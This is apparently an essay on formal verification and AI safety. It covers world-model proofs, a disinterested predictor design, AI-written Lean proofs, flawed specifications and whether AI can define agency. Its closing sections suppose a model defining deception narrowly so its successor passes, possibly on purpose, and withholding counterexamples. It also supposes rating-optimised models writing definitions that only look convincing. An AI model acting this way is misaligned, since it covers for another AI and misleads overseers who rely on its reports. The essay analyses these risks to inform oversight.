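In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed building safety arguments from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a checkable bound on the probability that it doesn't.

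For an insulin pump, the world model might be equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin and food, and the specification might be that blood sugar stays within a safe range. A verifier could then prove that the pump's software keeps it there for every meal the model allows, which testing individual meals could not establish. The proof wouldn't cover a tube coming loose unless the model included that possibility.

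The proposal does not need a definition of agency, because the proof is about the effects of the system's outputs, not its goals. It is much harder to apply to an AI agent that works on the internet, because the world model would have to include people and other software. The specification would also have to define harm, which again requires choosing a baseline, and the framework does not provide that definition.

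### An AI that has no stake in its predictions

Yoshua Bengio, who also contributed to that proposal, has since helped design an AI system that only makes predictions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that such a system could predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. Their argument is about a design, and some parts of the design are stated only as requirements.

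The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given its training data and starting assumptions. Before training, another process labels most sources as claims somebody made. For example, the Predictor learns from "a company stated that its drug is safe" and then has to estimate the probability that the drug is safe. The labelling is meant to stop it from imitating what people say or adopting the goals they express.

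The central definition is *consequence-invariance*, which requires that training never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happens when people use its predictions. Developers therefore cannot reward it for pleasing users or bringing about some state of the world, or keep whichever version led to the most sales. When the system is in use, a guardrail has the Predictor estimate the risk that releasing an answer would cause a specified harm, and withholds the answer if that risk is too high.

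Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind this guardrail, would raise the probability of the specified harm above a set threshold. They prove that training is unlikely to produce one, under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous Predictors are. They argue that to cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which few possible Predictors do and training does not reward.

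Much depends on those assumptions. Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular wrong answers, each with a 10 per cent chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. But if a single learned habit, such as underestimating risks in biology, produces all 20 errors, that chance equals the chance of learning the habit. The theorem assumes that such patterns remain rare, and researchers would have to show this for a real network.

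The guarantee also excludes misuse, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It is relative to what the Predictor could infer from its data, so it doesn't cover hazards that couldn't be inferred from that data. It doesn't cover the leading AI agents, which developers train partly by rewarding them for results.

Even so, the formal definition of consequence-invariance is useful because it concerns the training process, which auditors could examine by tracing where the training data and rewards come from and how developers choose between versions. The claim that an AI has no hidden goals is harder to audit because it concerns the inside of a network, which nobody can yet check reliably.

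## Does AI that proves theorems remove the difficulty?

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, often writing the proofs in Lean or Rocq, languages that let a computer check them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If only a shortage of proofs held back the study of agency, AI might soon remove the main difficulty.

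A theory of agency needs more than proofs. Someone also has to propose a definition and check that it matches the idea people cared about. A proof checker can verify only that the conclusions follow from the definition.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense proofs, because the checker rejects them and the model has to try again. But the checker takes the statement of the theorem as given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's "natural numbers" include 0. Someone who forgets this writes a false statement, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

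That mistake would come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe researchers asking an AI system to write a deliberately wrong step in Lean, that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and an impossible assumption implies anything, so the wrong answer became provable. The paper also cites a system whose Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5 per cent of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5 per cent of the time.

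Long definitions make this harder to check. The AI company Axiom produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because if one on the list were wrong, a real group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. A definition of agency can't easily get this kind of support, because there is no famous theorem about agents that everyone already believes.

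AI systems also write definitions. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, including all its concepts. Mathematicians call this formalisation too, but the AI only had to translate concepts that were already exact. Nobody has written a comparable reference work on agency for an AI to translate.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

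In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, had Claude write machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced the results. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library vast numbers of varied inputs and check for failures. The researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program.

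According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. Each one exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them one at a time could never establish this. In simplified form, the property is:

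$$\text{for every } x \text{ under 64 MB, there is an } n \text{ such that } \text{step}^n(s_x) \text{ is a normal exit}$$

Here $s_x$ is the machine's state when the program starts with input $x$, and "step" is the processor's rule for moving from one state to the next. A crash or a forbidden memory access puts the modelled machine into an error state that it never leaves, so it never exits normally.

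People can give an exact definition of "cannot crash with a memory error" because the processor follows precise, published rules. The same definition works for a library that reads photographs and one that reads web pages, so nobody has to define what either library is for. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a similar strategy, in which people define once how to produce specifications for a whole class of tasks. The human effort then stays the same however many tasks the AI completes.

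The guarantee is narrow, since a program that ignored its input and stopped immediately would satisfy it. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and hardware that behaves as modelled. Claude had to fix bugs in some libraries before it could prove anything about them, and it failed to prove some of the other targets.

Many serious faults never cause a crash. For example, an online shop might let a customer order minus one book and then credit the price to the customer's account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as conflicts with implicit rules for how a program should work. Automated tools rarely detect them, because each program has different rules and the developers may never have written them down.

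Proofs can establish more where written rules exist. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, describes a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To test whether it behaved like the standard interpreter, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched 99.95 per cent of the time, and the rest were known edge cases. The proof could not have replaced this comparison, and a definition of agency can't be tested the same way because there is no standard version to compare it with.

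"Does no harm" is much harder to write down, because it requires a model of everyone an AI agent affects and a choice between rival definitions of harm. The library proofs needed only a model of one computer.

### Resolution's formalisation

The AI safety company Resolution, formerly called Sequent, applied AI to mathematics more closely related to alignment. In October 2026 it announced a Lean proof of the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. A singularity is a place where a shape defined by equations isn't smooth, such as where two lines cross. Roughly, Hironaka proved that any shape defined by equations is the image of a smooth one.

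This matters for singular learning theory, which studies how many of a network's possible settings give nearly perfect results. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1. The table compares two ways its error could depend on them:

| Error | Perfect settings | Share of settings with an error below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| $a^2 + b^2$ | A single point | 0.008 per cent |
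| $a^2 b^2$ | Two crossing lines | 5.6 per cent |

A randomly chosen setting is about 700 times as likely to be nearly perfect in the second case. The theory uses volumes like these to study what networks learn and how well it carries over to new data. The perfect settings of a real network form a much more complicated shape. Hironaka's theorem makes it possible to choose coordinates in which the error near any point behaves like a product of powers, such as $a^2 b^2$, and the volume can then be calculated.

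Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how the company did it. A researcher first worked with AI agents on two plans: one that people could easily follow, and a 112-page version that divided the work into tiny steps and stayed close to the published literature. A manager agent then carried out the detailed plan by starting other agents to work out arguments, write Lean and check that the project was on track. The agents took about a week, used an estimated $135,000 worth of AI, and wrote about 600,000 lines.

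So people chose the theorem and guided the plan, and earlier mathematicians had supplied the definitions and the proof. Resolution now has a library that its agents can build on, and has already used it to extend parts of singular learning theory. It expects this work to give a better understanding of sampling. Its eventual aim is to shape how models learn, which it calls "patterning".

That is a gain for safety research, because few start-ups could previously have afforded such a project. But the Lean proof can't show that the volume of nearly perfect settings is the right thing to measure in a network, and the theorem doesn't define a goal or an agent.

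A more surprising proof appeared in December. Hironaka's theorem doesn't cover shapes defined over certain other number systems, and an anonymous sender gave Bhatt and Kollár a Lean proof for those cases. They published all 4.5 million lines in *Resolutions* (Bhatt and Kollár, 2026) after their computers had spent several days checking them. A language model wrote the accompanying explanations, and Bhatt and Kollár do not guarantee that these describe the code correctly. A proof nobody can yet explain is enough to settle whether a theorem is true, but it is less useful to researchers who want to learn from it how agents work.

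### What researchers on agency report

In March 2026 Wentworth gave a discouraging account of AI help in his own field. His collaborator Lorell was trying to hand some of their work to language models about once a day. The models were most useful when they only had to find an answer that was already known. Occasionally they combined a few known facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. On anything novel they were nearly always useless, and wrote sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

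In later updates, the pair were more positive about AI for programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had begun to speed up their experiments dramatically, although its judgement about research code was still mediocre. The next generation of models was better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but it was too early to tell whether the new models could contribute new theory.

The natural-latent proof that Lorell announced in August overturned part of this assessment, but Wentworth and Lorell had already supplied the conjecture and definitions. Most of the successes reported between October and December also began with a question or concept that people had made exact. These successes show that models can now do much more than combine known facts, but they are only indirect evidence about whether models can find a good definition of agency.

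Describing software mathematically is a closer test, since whoever writes the description has to choose what to leave out. Tolmach and Klaus report that the head of Claude Code had Claude write such descriptions of an Anthropic toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. In another test, researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially returned the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd is based on. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. Across leading models, the descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

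Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that specifications need experts. But the 46 per cent figure comes from a benchmark by other researchers. A model asked to define agency might similarly produce a polished version of expected-utility theory, because that is what most of the literature contains.

### Could AI find the definitions too?

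These weaknesses may not last, partly because testing a definition often means proving something about it. An AI could quickly show, for example, that even a rock maximises some utility function. Researchers could use it to test thousands of other candidate definitions against a rock, a thermostat and a mouse, and to prove which definitions are equivalent. It took people about two months to find the error in Wentworth and Lorell's published proof, and AI that proves theorems easily would make such checks routine. RESI already plans to use AI tools at every stage of developing its definitions.

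Proving theorems also involves some invention. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, Claude had to state thousands of intermediate results in a useful form, even though it was working from known mathematics. Mathematicians often choose a definition because it makes good theorems possible, so a system that can work out which theorems follow from a definition may learn to choose good definitions.

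AI that proves theorems may not remove the difficulty, mainly because developers can train a model to prove theorems by rewarding every proof that passes the checker, but no program can score how well a definition captures what people mean by "agent". Developers could use human ratings instead, but a model optimised for those ratings might learn to write definitions that merely look convincing. Progress in proving theorems is therefore an unreliable guide to how soon AI will be good at defining things.

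### Letting a system define its own test

Suppose developers ask a model to define deception, then use the definition to decide whether its successor is safe to release. The model proposes that a system deceives someone only if it states something it believes to be false. The definition is exact, and an AI prover could derive correct theorems from it. But a successor that misled people by leaving out important facts would count as non-deceptive under this definition and pass.

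The model may not have planned this. It might have learned from human writing that lies are the typical case of deception, or been rewarded in training for completing proofs, which is easier when the statement is weaker. A model deliberately protecting its successor could propose the same definition, and the proofs would not reveal whether it was deliberate. Tolmach and Klaus warn about the ordinary version of this problem, in which one AI writes the description of a program, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the description or the specification.

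The 123-library project reduced this risk because its specifications came from existing tests, so Claude didn't choose its own standard. People can also read a definition far more easily than the proofs built on it. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, while Claude's proof is 13 million lines long. A definition of deception that was 5,600 lines long would lose much of this advantage.

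Developers can also ask an AI for counterexamples without trusting its judgement. If it describes a system that misleads people and still satisfies the definition, they can see the problem for themselves, whatever the AI's motives. They should be more careful about drawing conclusions when it reports none, because it may have missed a counterexample or withheld one.
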